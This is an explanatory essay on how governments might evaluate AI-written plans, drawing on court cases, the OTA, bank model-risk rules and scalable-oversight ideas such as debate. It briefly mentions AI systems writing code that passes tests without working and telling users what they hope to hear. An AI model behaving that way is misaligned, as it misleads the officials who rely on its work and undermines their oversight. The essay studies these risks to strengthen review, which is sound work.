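# How governments could assess strategies written by advanced AI

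## What it means to evaluate a plan written by AI

Governments now have to decide whether to act on plans written by AI systems, including draft regulations, policy papers and options for military commanders. Suppose an official in a transport ministry receives a four-hundred-page AI-written proposal for a new way to regulate rail freight. It is carefully argued, it addresses objections the official had not thought of, and nobody on the staff could have written it. The official has to advise the minister by the end of the month, and needs a way to judge the plan that relies on more than how impressive it seems.

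The cases on public record are more ordinary. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its employees how Google's Gemini model could draft federal regulations, and the presenter said the model could do 80% to 90% of the work, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, since Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce one. Zerzan's standard for the rules was "good enough", according to meeting notes in Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), which republished the ProPublica story. The department's lawyers and engineers could write such rules themselves, given months. Their difficulty is that drafts may arrive faster than anyone can read them, whereas extra months would not obviously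 help with the rail freight plan.

### Judging the plan and testing the model

An *AI-generated plan* is a set of proposed actions, with reasons and predicted effects, that an AI system wrote wholly or mainly for an institution to carry out. Larger and longer plans are usually called strategies. *Plan evaluation* means judging whether a particular plan is sound, lawful and worth carrying out. An institution's ability to do this is limited by its *evaluation capacity*, which is the people, tools, access, legal powers, time and independence that let it reach its own judgement. A ministry with many good economists still lacks enough evaluation capacity if the AI system's supplier will not let them see the instructions and data it used, or if their careers depend on the plan going ahead.

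Much of what governments call AI evaluation is *model evaluation*, which tests what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, rather than judging a particular plan it has written. In the United States, a centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, examines commercial AI systems for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after their release and informs policymakers about the risks. It moved to the Cabinet Office under the reorganisation described in that department's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Neither body lists judging plans received by ministries among its tasks.

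Evaluating a model and evaluating a plan it wrote can give different results. A model that passed every test may write a bad plan because it was given last year's figures or because the task was outside what the tests covered. It is also possible for a good plan to come from a model that nobody understands. Similarly, a mathematical theorem is true if every step of its proof follows, whoever wrote the proof.

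*AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* (Turobov, 2025) uses a small test to explore the gap between AI's test scores and its political judgement. Turobov gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, the British government's scheme for compensating people infected by contaminated blood, along with criticism of the scheme, and asked it to respond as a member of a high-level political committee. The model advised against adopting the regulations and recommended sending them back for timelines, adjudication criteria and a budget to be added. Turobov thought this was not a sensible political decision because it treated a moral question as a procedural one. The test is weak evidence about AI, since it used one prompt on a model now long out of date, and only Turobov's own opinion marks the answer as wrong. A cautious civil servant might have asked for the same budget. The test does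 show that political advice is hard to grade when there is no *ground truth*, an agreed correct answer to score it against.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) argues that excellent benchmark results do not amount to reliability inside an institution, because the leading systems do very well in some hard domains and still fail at tasks that look simpler. A ministry also cannot trust a plan on the strength of the safety work done on the model that wrote it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter on 30 November 2026 in which AISI wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Model evaluations can still help a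 reviewer decide what to check in a plan, for example if tests show that the model tends to invent sources or tell users what they hope to hear.

### Five questions for a reviewer

The reviewer may be an official, an outside expert or another AI system. Whoever it is has five things to establish:

1. Are the factual premises true?
2. Are the steps feasible and lawful?
3. Would the predicted effects follow?
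4. What is missing, and whose aims does the plan serve?
5. What happens if it is wrong?

An American court case from the summer of 2026 touches on all five. In June the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled funding for more than 50 programmes that teach young people how to prevent pregnancy and infections, and issued new conditions for future grants that emphasised abstinence. Several grantees sued, and in August a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, blocked the new conditions while the suit continues. It is unclear how much of the grant documents an AI system wrote. Cooper inferred that AI was used from the state of the citations. The documents may not count as an AI-generated plan, but the questions that apply to such a plan also applied to them.

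The documents did badly on their premises. They cited seven articles, of which two appeared to be invented and three more were missing from the journals credited with them, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026). Looking up a reference is one of the easiest checks to make, yet institutions keep failing to do it. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in the spring of 2026, and the minister responsible withdrew it within weeks after fictitious sources were found in its reference list, according to AllAfrica's *South Africa*. At least six of the 67 sources were fictitious, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, which also reports that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a European Union cybersecurity report were incorrect. The consultancy Deloitte wrote a report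 for a Canadian province on the shortage of nurses and doctors that credited real researchers with studies that do not exist, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). A false footnote does not make a recommendation wrong, but it is easier to catch than a false premise with no footnote, and the South African draft still got past the whole cabinet before anyone outside it checked the sources.

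On the law, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) quotes Cooper as writing that the administration may hold its own views on teenage pregnancy but may not impose conditions that Congress did not intend or that are "unreasonable or unexplained". The word "unexplained" matters for AI-generated plans. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) explains that a US agency issuing a binding regulation must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and then give a detailed legal and policy justification, which courts may check for errors of fact and logic. An official who cannot follow a plan's reasoning cannot reliably predict whether it would survive that review. Feasibility is a separate matter. The people who run a service often know things that are in no document the AI system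 could have read, such as whether there are enough inspectors or whether the old computer system can hold the new form.

A plan can have true premises and lawful steps and still have no effect. Langreo reports that specialists in sex education objected to the new grant conditions for this reason. In their view, nobody has shown that teaching abstinence alone changes young people's behavior. To settle such a dispute, a reviewer needs evidence of what the measure causes, ideally from comparing places that tried it with similar places that did not.

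Checking every sentence in a plan does not reveal what the plan leaves out. To find omissions, a reviewer needs a separate list of what the plan should cover, such as who pays, which alternatives the author dropped, and which towns lie along the railway line. The reviewer should leave the choice of goals to the minister, as Cooper left the choice of policy to the administration, but can check whether the plan pursues the goals that the minister or the legislature set. This is harder than it sounds when the author is an AI, because the plan's priorities may come from the official who wrote the instructions or the company that trained the model, or nobody may have chosen them.

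The consequences of error also matter. Cooper could stop the new conditions but declined to restore the cancelled grants, an issue that probably belongs to another court, so the ruling did not return the money that programmes lost in June. Xavier would have public institutions classify each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and the reversibility of error. Reversibility seems the most useful of these for reviewing plans, because it determines how sure the reviewer needs to be about everything else. A pilot scheme in one district that the ministry can quickly cancel needs less certainty than a blockade.

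### From proofs to foreign policy

How well a reviewer can answer these questions depends on what the AI system has produced. Formal proofs are among the easiest outputs to check. A proof-checking program checks the argument line by line and accepts or rejects it, so the reviewer doesn't need to understand the proof or trust its author. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

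Reviewers usually can't be certain that software works correctly, so they test it on a sample of cases. When a program fails, they can often reproduce the failure and find its cause. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and an AI system that has learned what the tests look for may write code that passes them without doing what it is meant to do.

A tactical military plan has to work against an opponent who is trying to make it fail. Staff officers can check the distances, fuel and timings in a *course of action*, the military term for one detailed option for achieving a commander's aim. They can also test it against a simulated enemy, as happened in some military trials of AI planning tools, but the result is only as good as the simulated enemy. Whether the plan works usually becomes clear within hours or days of the order.

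The effects of a regulation take years to measure. Firms adapt to the new rule, look for gaps in it and sometimes move elsewhere, and the people who wrote it may have left by the time anyone can measure what it did. Regulations are easier to review than battle plans in one respect, because lawyers can compare the text with a statute and a public comment period brings in people who know the industry. Any ranking of plans by how easy they are to check is therefore rough, since reviewers may be able to check the premises and lawfulness of one kind of plan but very little about its effects.

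Economists cannot observe what would have happened if the government had left a tax alone, so they estimate the effect of an economic policy with models, and different models give different answers. Households and firms also change their behaviour once they expect a policy, which can change the patterns in old data that the forecast relies on. And because gains and losses fall on different people, those who agree on a forecast can still dispute whether the outcome counts as success.

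Foreign policy has all of these problems, and it also involves other governments that hide what they want and mistakes that may be impossible to undo. A reviewer can check a proof without considering who wrote it, but nobody can confirm in advance that a ceasefire plan will work. Much of a reader's confidence in the plan therefore comes from beliefs about its author, and the review becomes more like an assessment of the model again. That is a poor substitute for assessing the plan itself, for the reasons given above, but it is hard to avoid.

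### Why foreign policy is the hard end

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, trace the trouble to three difficulties, which they call representation, inference and specification.

Representation is the problem of describing a situation in a form that a test can use. Players of the board game *Diplomacy* negotiate and fight over a fixed map under fixed rules, but real negotiators can abolish the institution that enforces the rules, and no list covers all the packages, threats and legal instruments open to them. A test that offers a model four options therefore measures something much narrower than diplomatic judgement, though Pozniak and Sania allow that it may be useful for a narrow subtask.

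Inference here means working out what is true from noisy information. Suppose a neighbouring state moves troops to the border during talks over a trade route. It may be about to attack, or it may be bluffing to get better terms, in which case it has reason to make the bluff look real. An AI-generated plan treats the move as a bluff, the government holds firm and the troops go home. To score the plan fairly, reviewers would need to know what the neighbour had intended, which it may never disclose, and how it would have responded to a different reply, which nobody can observe.

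Specification is the problem of stating what counts as success. A government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival, and these goals conflict. Pozniak and Sania point out that nobody can meaningfully compare an AI agent scored on the economic results of trade talks with one scored on how long a ceasefire held. Choosing the measure is partly a political decision, so a high score may mean only that the plan fits the priorities of whoever designed the test.

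They conclude that verifying outcomes beforehand is often structurally impossible in this field, since the consequences of a diplomatic decision can take years to unfold, involve actors nobody had considered and be hard to trace to any one choice. They propose checking the process instead, by splitting the work into bounded tasks that people can assess separately.

They also tried to measure how much research exists. They screened the titles and, where available, the abstracts of 79,954 records dated from 2018 to 22 April 2026, using a keyword search to pick out candidates. A language model, GPT-5.5, then sorted 1,370 records, including a sample of 500 that the keyword search had rejected, and the two researchers checked the apparent hits by hand. Twelve papers were directly relevant. Five deal with real-world statecraft, for example by comparing language models with human experts in wargames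 or by looking for bias over disputed territory. The other seven use games as a proxy, with six using *Diplomacy* and one using a game in the style of *Civilization*. A wider group of 413 papers met looser criteria, but most of those concern cyber and information operations or negotiation in general.

The share, about 0.015%, means little because the records come largely from general AI research unrelated to diplomacy. The count of twelve matters more, and it is probably a little low. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that they did not screen full texts and that governments or their suppliers may have classified evaluations that no public search would find. They add that some critics would object to benchmarking foreign policy at all, and that better tests could also improve systems for coercion and deception. They found no missed paper of the strict kind in a sample of 500 rejected records.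 That result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of around 0.6%, or several hundred papers in a pool of this size, but the keyword search found all 17 papers they had chosen beforehand as a check, which makes a miss on that scale unlikely. Even the five real-world studies, to judge by their subjects, mostly examine how models behave, such as whether they escalate a crisis, so there must be even less public research on whether a given AI-generated plan was any good.

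People who take this problem seriously disagree about what governments should do. Some want public bodies with expert reviewers who can analyze a plan without help from the company that sold the AI system. Others expect that human reviewers will never read fast enough or well enough, and that only AI systems can check other AI systems' plans at scale. A third group would let governments try a plan before fully settling whether it is good, as long as they start small and can reverse it until it has proved itself. Still others think that neither humans nor AI systems can reach a justified verdict on certain plans before they are carried out, so a government that adopts one must do so knowing that nobody has verified it.

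## The view that governments need their own expert reviewers

Supporters of this view want a permanent public body to review AI-generated plans, because they do not expect anyone else to review them properly. The company that supplied the AI system wants a satisfied customer, the ministry may already have promised the plan's savings, and the official advising the minister probably lacks the time and training to find the plan's faults.

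*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes this case for policing. Its argument is close to the case for reviewing AI-written plans, because one risk it describes is that an AI-written analysis reads well but is wrong, and shapes an operational decision. Few people can evaluate such work, and police forces cannot each hire a team of them. The paper therefore proposes pooling them in one body, independent of the suppliers, the police and the parts of government that have staked their reputation on AI saving money. The body would decide which uses to allow and could suspend its permission when a supplier changes the underlying model. It would also publish its methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them, because otherwise nobody could check its evaluations. The paper acknowledges that no country has such a body. It also proposes that police forces pause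 operational use of general-purpose AI until the evidence for it exists. Governments seem least likely to accept this proposal.

Some people who hold this view would want reviewers to have more than expertise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. Warning, auditing and recommending do not count as control under this definition. The paper is mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, where outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Reviewers in a ministry would be in the same position if their memo reached the minister after the decision had been announced.

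The nearest thing to a working model may be the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026). Manufacturers must supply evidence that any qualified person could review, and the agency can withdraw a product it has approved. Rost rates its accountability as strong, though this is one analyst's judgement. Rost also notes that FDA reviewers can still assess most of these devices because each does a narrow task, and that the agency had authorised no generative AI device. Medical regulators can also ask for trials on patients, which have no equivalent in foreign policy because nobody can try two policies on matched countries.

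Most advocates of public expertise in AI are thinking of institutes that test models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* finds that the American centre (since renamed CAISSI) has the right experts but lacks money, authority and influence. It presents Britain's AISI as stronger, although AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators cannot audit AI companies unless government does its own evaluations, and accepts that more regulatory capacity brings a risk of abuse.

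Part of this carries over to judging plans. A testing institute has staff who know how AI systems fail, computers for running those systems safely, and working relations with the companies, but it lacks experts in the subjects that plans cover, such as rail freight. A test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks can be reused on the next model, whereas each plan needs a new review. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* asks whether a specialised AI regulator is needed or whether existing departments could take on the work. For plans, the answer is probably a mixture in which a central group of AI specialists works with experts in each plan's field.

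### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had a body that did something similar, and some advocates want legislatures to have one again. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. The law required it to identify the probable effects of technologies and, where possible, to work out cause and effect, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally by party, set its policies, according to OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

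Committees of Congress asked for the studies, and the office sent each finished report to Congress and the public at the same time. It produced nearly 800 reports on subjects from medicine to space, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. A 1989 report covered expanding the electric power grid. In *The OTA Legacy*, the office described its work as deeper and more technical than that of the two other agencies serving Congress. Of these, the Congressional Research Service answered legislators' questions quickly, and the General Accounting Office mainly evaluated existing programmes.

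The office closed on 29 September 1995. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, Republican leaders wanted to reduce spending and streamline the government, and the Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the office's duties. The closure saved $22 million a year and ended 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). An attempt to save the office in the Senate failed by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The office closed despite being widely praised for impartial advice, as Leary reported in the New York Times article *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (1995). The savings were tiny relative to the federal budget, so money seems unlikely to have been the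 only reason, although a Congress that planned to cut other budgets had a reason to start with its own.

The claim that others could do the work looks weak in hindsight. Sargent's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019 and then opened a dedicated office for them. The comparison with the OTA's output is rough, because other bodies were also advising Congress and the OTA's total probably includes many shorter papers. A later study for Congress recommended strengthening the existing agencies. According to the same report, the study did not evaluate reopening the OTA, because Congress had been building up the GAO's capacity.

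The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a partly encouraging precedent for people who want to review AI-generated plans. It gave legislators technical advice that did not come from the executive or from industry, and both parties had members on its board. But it could only inform Congress, not block decisions. It also published only about three dozen reports a year, at a time when a ministry might take a year to write a plan. AI could write plans much faster than an office working at that pace could review them.

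### Effective challenge

Banks have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades, because they lend and invest using statistical models that many of their managers cannot follow. American supervisors address it with a principle called *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Under the guidance, this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. An expert whose bonus rises with mortgage sales has the wrong incentives to review the mortgage model, and a skilled junior analyst lacks influence if nobody has to answer their memos.

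Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model generally had no part in building or using it and no stake in whether it was found valid. They checked whether the design made sense, monitored the model in use and compared its predictions with what happened. The bank also had to keep documentation that someone unfamiliar with the model could understand. Most of these practices apply easily to plans. Comparing predictions with outcomes is harder because a government may carry out a plan only once, but it could record what each AI system predicted in earlier plans and how those predictions turned out.

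The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter dated 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge, by reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It has less force, because supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this exclusion for leaving bankers to work out the controls themselves. The most developed official account of how to challenge a machine's advice therefore does not cover the kind of system that writes plans.

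*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) compares AI with the scorecards banks used to decide on loans. A scorecard was a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same for some time, so a supervisor could read it and ask why each factor was there. Banks now rent AI models that change continuously and behave probabilistically, so the same question may get a different answer the next day. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to approve the model. It matters less for a plan, because the text stays the same once the ministry has received it. Reviewers need the original version of the model only if they want to run it again.

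### Basel II

The hardest case for this view also comes from banking. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own models to help calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they needed. The higher a model's estimate of a loan's risk, the more capital the bank needed, so banks gained from low estimates. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) use the agreement as a warning in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They write that banks disclosed their risk models, but regulators lacked the technical capacity to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible only in the financial crisis of 2008.

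The German evidence is more detailed and in some ways more troubling. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that supervisors there had to approve each model and withheld approval until they were comfortable with its reliability. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisors did not have the resources to examine them all at once.

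This delay let Behn and colleagues compare banks' estimates for loans under the old and new rules. Banks estimated the chance of default for both groups, but the estimate affected required capital only for loans under the new rules. A single firm might have one loan of each kind from different banks. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year, so their estimates should have been close. Instead, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower for loans under the new rules, where a lower estimate reduced the capital a bank needed. At the median estimate, correcting a gap of that size would raise required capital by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. If the calculation had used actual default rates, the banks in the study would have needed another €34.7 billion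 of capital for these loans, or 76% more.

Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when the rules changed, and the error was largest for new loans. A bank could get a lower estimate without changing the approved model, for example by leaving out a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers. A supervisor who had checked every equation might still have missed this.

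The supervisors were short of staff, as supporters of public reviewers can point out. More staff would have helped with the queue of models, but not necessarily with judgements that left no trace in the documents. An independent figure to compare with the bank's might have helped with those. According to a footnote in the paper, the effect was weaker for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, possibly because the rating gave the supervisor such a figure. Only 0.1% of the firms had one, so the evidence is slight, but the idea is sensible. Reviewers of an AI-generated plan should make their own estimates of its most important numbers, preferably before they see the plan's.

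Behn and colleagues also say their results support simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. Governments could similarly ask the AI system for a version of its plan that reviewers can check, even if that version's predicted results are slightly worse.

### Staff, tools, access and powers

Engin and colleagues list six things a governing institution must be able to do with digital systems: use them, understand them, inspect them, challenge their operators' claims, enforce the rules, and adapt as the systems change. The same list, applied to plans, gives a fairly concrete description of what a government must be able to do with them.

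The staff would include subject experts and AI specialists, working on the same plan. An energy engineer can see that a proposed power line crosses a mountain, which an AI specialist will miss. But the engineer may not realise, as the specialist will, that the AI system tends to agree with whatever the user suggested. Most plans also need a lawyer, a statistician and someone who has run the service in question.

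The body would need programs that simulate a power grid, an economy or a battlefield, and the government data to run them. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) suggests that financial authorities could use AI models as artificial laboratories for trying out policies. These would extend agent-based simulations, in which many imaginary banks or households each respond to the policy in their own way. Much of the data would be secret or commercially sensitive, so the body would also need secure computers on which neither the ministry nor the supplier could watch what the reviewers were testing.

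Reviewers need access as much as they need tools. They should be able to see the plan's sources, the prompts (the instructions that officials gave the AI system) and the alternatives that the system or the officials rejected. For example, a plan to close rural hospitals may look like neutral advice until reviewers see that officials asked the system for reasons to close them.

Reviewers should also be able to rerun the same version of the model with changed premises. Suppose a plan recommends a new port because trade will grow by 4% a year. The reviewers change the figure to 1% and run the model several times, since its answers vary. If it still recommends the port in nearly every run, the growth forecast was probably not the real basis for the recommendation. The reviewers then need to look for another justification, though the result does not show that the port is a bad idea.

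Engin and colleagues point out that institutions often lose these abilities when they buy a system, before anyone has used it. If a ministry's contract doesn't include access to prompts, logs and old versions, the supplier may have deleted them or may charge a fee for them. The body would therefore need a legal power to demand information from suppliers and ministries, with penalties for refusing. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers, modelled on bank supervision, in which supervisors receive regular reports and can try to replicate surprising safety results themselves.

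Whether the body should be able to veto a plan is a harder question. The policing proposal would give its regulator that power over uses of AI. For a national strategy, a veto would let unelected experts overrule ministers on questions of value. A power to delay seems more suitable. The ministry could not start the plan until the minister had answered the reviewers' main objections in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar record for decisions about AI systems, including the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

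The law needs to protect reviewers' independence. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores oversight bodies on their freedom from political and corporate influence, their legal authority, their dedicated funding and their mix of technical, legal and ethical expertise. When reviewers judge plans, the government itself often has the most to gain from a favourable review. A ministry should therefore not be able to choose its own reviewers or cut their budget after a bad report, and the head of the review body should have a fixed term.

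### Buying the judgement in

A government might get some of this without employing everyone directly. It could keep a standing panel of outside experts, as the FDA does with its advisory committees, or pay research centres to keep a team ready. Sargent mentions that Congress could fund more technology assessments by the National Academies, which bring together outside scientists. These arrangements give access to people who would never take a civil service job, but those people may be busy when the plan arrives.

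Governments could also license *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that check AI systems under public supervision. The Great American AI Act, a bill that two members of Congress have drafted but not introduced, would have CAISSI license and oversee such organisations, according to Transformer. The largest AI companies would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors over government ones because the technology changes fast, the work is highly specialised, and leaving most of it to private bodies prevents one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. Government would still set standards of competence and independence, accredit the auditors and punish negligent audits.

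Critics fear capture, in which reviewers come to serve the people they review. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may favour one who asks few questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues require outside checkers to be neither paid by the organisation they check nor answerable to it. The proposal's defenders can reply that a regulator could collect a levy from all suppliers, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat a sample of the audits. They can add that public bodies are open to capture too, including by ministers.

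The reply has merit, but it assumes that the regulator can recognise a negligent audit. The regulator needs its own experts to do that, so hiring outside ones means it needs fewer permanent staff, but still some. All these proposals also concern auditing AI companies and their models. If a ministry hires an organisation to verify a plan, the ministry is the customer that wants a favourable answer, so the levy and the power to assign reviewers would have to apply to ministries as well.

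### An invented example: rationing electricity

The following case is invented, and its hours are guesses. A country expects to be 1,200 megawatts short of electricity on winter evenings for six weeks. The energy ministry receives a 180-page AI-generated plan for rationing. Factories that volunteer to shut down for a payment will save 500 megawatts, and an appeal to households to use less will save 200. The remaining 500 will come from cutting off five of the country's 60 districts at a time, each of which uses about 100 megawatts. With two periods of two hours every evening, each district loses power one evening in six. The review body divides the work like this:

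| Question | Who | Tools | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the premises true? | Grid engineer, statistician, research assistant | Register of power stations, past demand, reference search | 20 |
| Is it feasible and lawful? | Distribution engineer, energy lawyer | Simulator of the local network, emergency legislation | 26 |
| Would the effects follow? | Grid engineer, economist, AI specialist | Simulator of household demand, copy of the AI system | 44 |
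| What is missing, and whose aims does it serve? | Public health doctor, two district officials, AI specialist | Checklist written before reading the plan, prompts, rejected drafts | 24 |
| What if it is wrong? | Emergency planner with seven colleagues | Half-day exercise on paper | 32 |

The grid engineer finds that the plan counts a 150-megawatt power station that closed in October, so the real shortage is 1,350 megawatts. The lawyer has no objection to the payments or the cuts. The distribution engineer finds that nine districts share a power line with a hospital and cannot be cut off without cutting off the hospital too, which leaves 51 districts for the cuts.

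The economist looks at earlier appeals to save electricity and expects this one to save 100 megawatts, half of what the plan assumes. With these corrections, the cuts have to save 750 megawatts, so the ministry must cut off eight districts at a time, and each district loses power about one evening in three. The simulator also shows a surge when power returns, because all the heaters in a district switch on together, so the engineer recommends reconnecting streets in stages. When the AI specialist gives the corrected figures to the AI system, most of its new drafts propose about the same rotation.

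The doctor's checklist includes people who depend on oxygen machines at home, and the plan does not mention them. The AI specialist finds in the prompt that an official asked for a plan that would keep industrial output as high as possible. Without that instruction, the system usually proposes compulsory cuts for factories and fewer cuts for households. The reviewers show the minister both versions without saying which is better, since the minister may not have known that there was a choice.

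In the exercise, the emergency planner asks what happens if the savings fall short on the coldest night. Automatic protection could disconnect whole regions, and restarting the grid might take days. A mistake about the total savings would be harder to correct than one about which district loses power, which can easily be fixed the next evening, so the reviewers advise keeping another 300 megawatts of cuts ready at short notice.

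Including ten hours for a lead reviewer to write the advice, the review takes 156 hours. Twelve people could finish it within a week if they already had the data, the simulators and the copy of the AI system. If they first had to negotiate for these, they might not finish before the end of winter.

The example suits this view well because engineers have understood power grids for a long time, and the same team could have written a rationing plan itself. If nobody on the team could have written the plan, the reviewers would probably still find the closed power station and the missing oxygen patients, but they might not be able to tell whether the central idea would work. The ministry can also send the reviewers' corrections to the AI system and have a new 180-page plan the same afternoon, and the reviewers may then have to redo much of their 156 hours of work.

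## The view that only AI can check AI plans at scale

Checking the invented electricity plan took 156 person-hours. The general counsel of the US Department of Transportation expected Gemini to draft a regulation in 20 minutes. At that speed, one AI system could draft 468 regulations in 156 hours. Hiring a few more reviewers would not close this gap. Some people conclude that AI systems must do most of the reviewing and must be about as capable as the systems that write the plans.

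The complexity of AI plans supports this view better than the speed at which AI can write them. No ministry needs 468 regulations, and a government could refuse to consider more than one version of a plan each month, but it would find complexity harder to limit. If a plan depends on how ten thousand firms react to one another's prices, a person can read every page and still be unable to say whether it will work. An AI reviewer about as capable as the AI that wrote the plan might be able to, and could repeat its review within minutes whenever the ministry changed the plan.

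### The adoption gap

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) makes the broader argument that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private firms and will lose the ability to oversee them. Companies that use advanced AI could act too fast for regulators to follow. Agencies without experienced staff could not compare rival products or supervise their suppliers, which would give those suppliers more influence over policy. An agency that used AI well could also gain power within government by taking over work from agencies that did not.

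In early 2025, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense held 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen because its causes persist: scarce technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems, and little reward for officials who risk trying something new. These figures are old, and they measure adoption rather than oversight. A link between adoption and oversight is plausible, but the support for it is mostly reasoning.

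Vaintrob also warns against hasty adoption. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might influence what they recommend or gain access to secret data, and agencies might use unreliable systems where mistakes are dangerous. But waiting could make haste more likely, because after a crisis, an agency that had put off using AI might install it in weeks, with little testing and perhaps only one or two suppliers to choose from. Vaintrob therefore recommends gradual adoption, more technical staff, testing before high-stakes use, and people who can take over if the systems fail. Vaintrob also recommends having teams of experts outside government ready to help if adoption is rushed anyway.

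Critics worry that governments that depend on AI companies will be reluctant to restrict them. They also doubt that competence is the main obstacle to good regulation, since a government can understand a risk and still not want to act. Vaintrob acknowledges the danger of dependence but thinks a government without its own expertise would be more exposed to it. For plan review, the clearest danger is that a ministry buys from the same company both the system that writes its plans and the system that checks them. If the company withdrew its product or raised the price, the ministry could neither write plans nor check them.

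### Separating the roles

Drexler, an Oxford researcher, proposes dividing the work between people and AI systems in what he calls the *open agency model*. Officials give a goal and a budget to several AI systems, which propose different plans. Other systems compare and criticise the plans, and people choose one. A follow-up article, *Role Architectures*, describes choice as "a human function". Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own budget and schedule, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

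Separating planning from action is meant to get useful work from systems that occasionally make serious mistakes, by limiting how much depends on any one proposal, review or action. It also puts the plan in writing, so reviewers can reject it if it is poorly explained. A single system that planned and acted by itself might never need to write its plan down.

People still have to choose between plans they may not fully understand, so they depend heavily on the critics. Drexler notes that the model describes roles rather than separate AI systems, and that one very capable system could fill all of them. That would save money, but a critic that is a copy of the system that wrote the plan may miss the same problems. People also need a way to decide which is right when the two disagree.

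### How debate works

*Debate* is one answer to this last problem. It is a form of *scalable oversight*, a set of methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks as the winner the one that gave the most useful true information, so one system can win only if the other loses. The method depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

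"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither system expects another statement to change the judge's mind, so the judge never has to hear about beaches, prices or the weather in June.

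Checking one disputed step may settle a long argument, because a strong critic attacks the weakest point it can find. If that attack fails, the rest of the argument is probably sound. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after two professionals finish the game.

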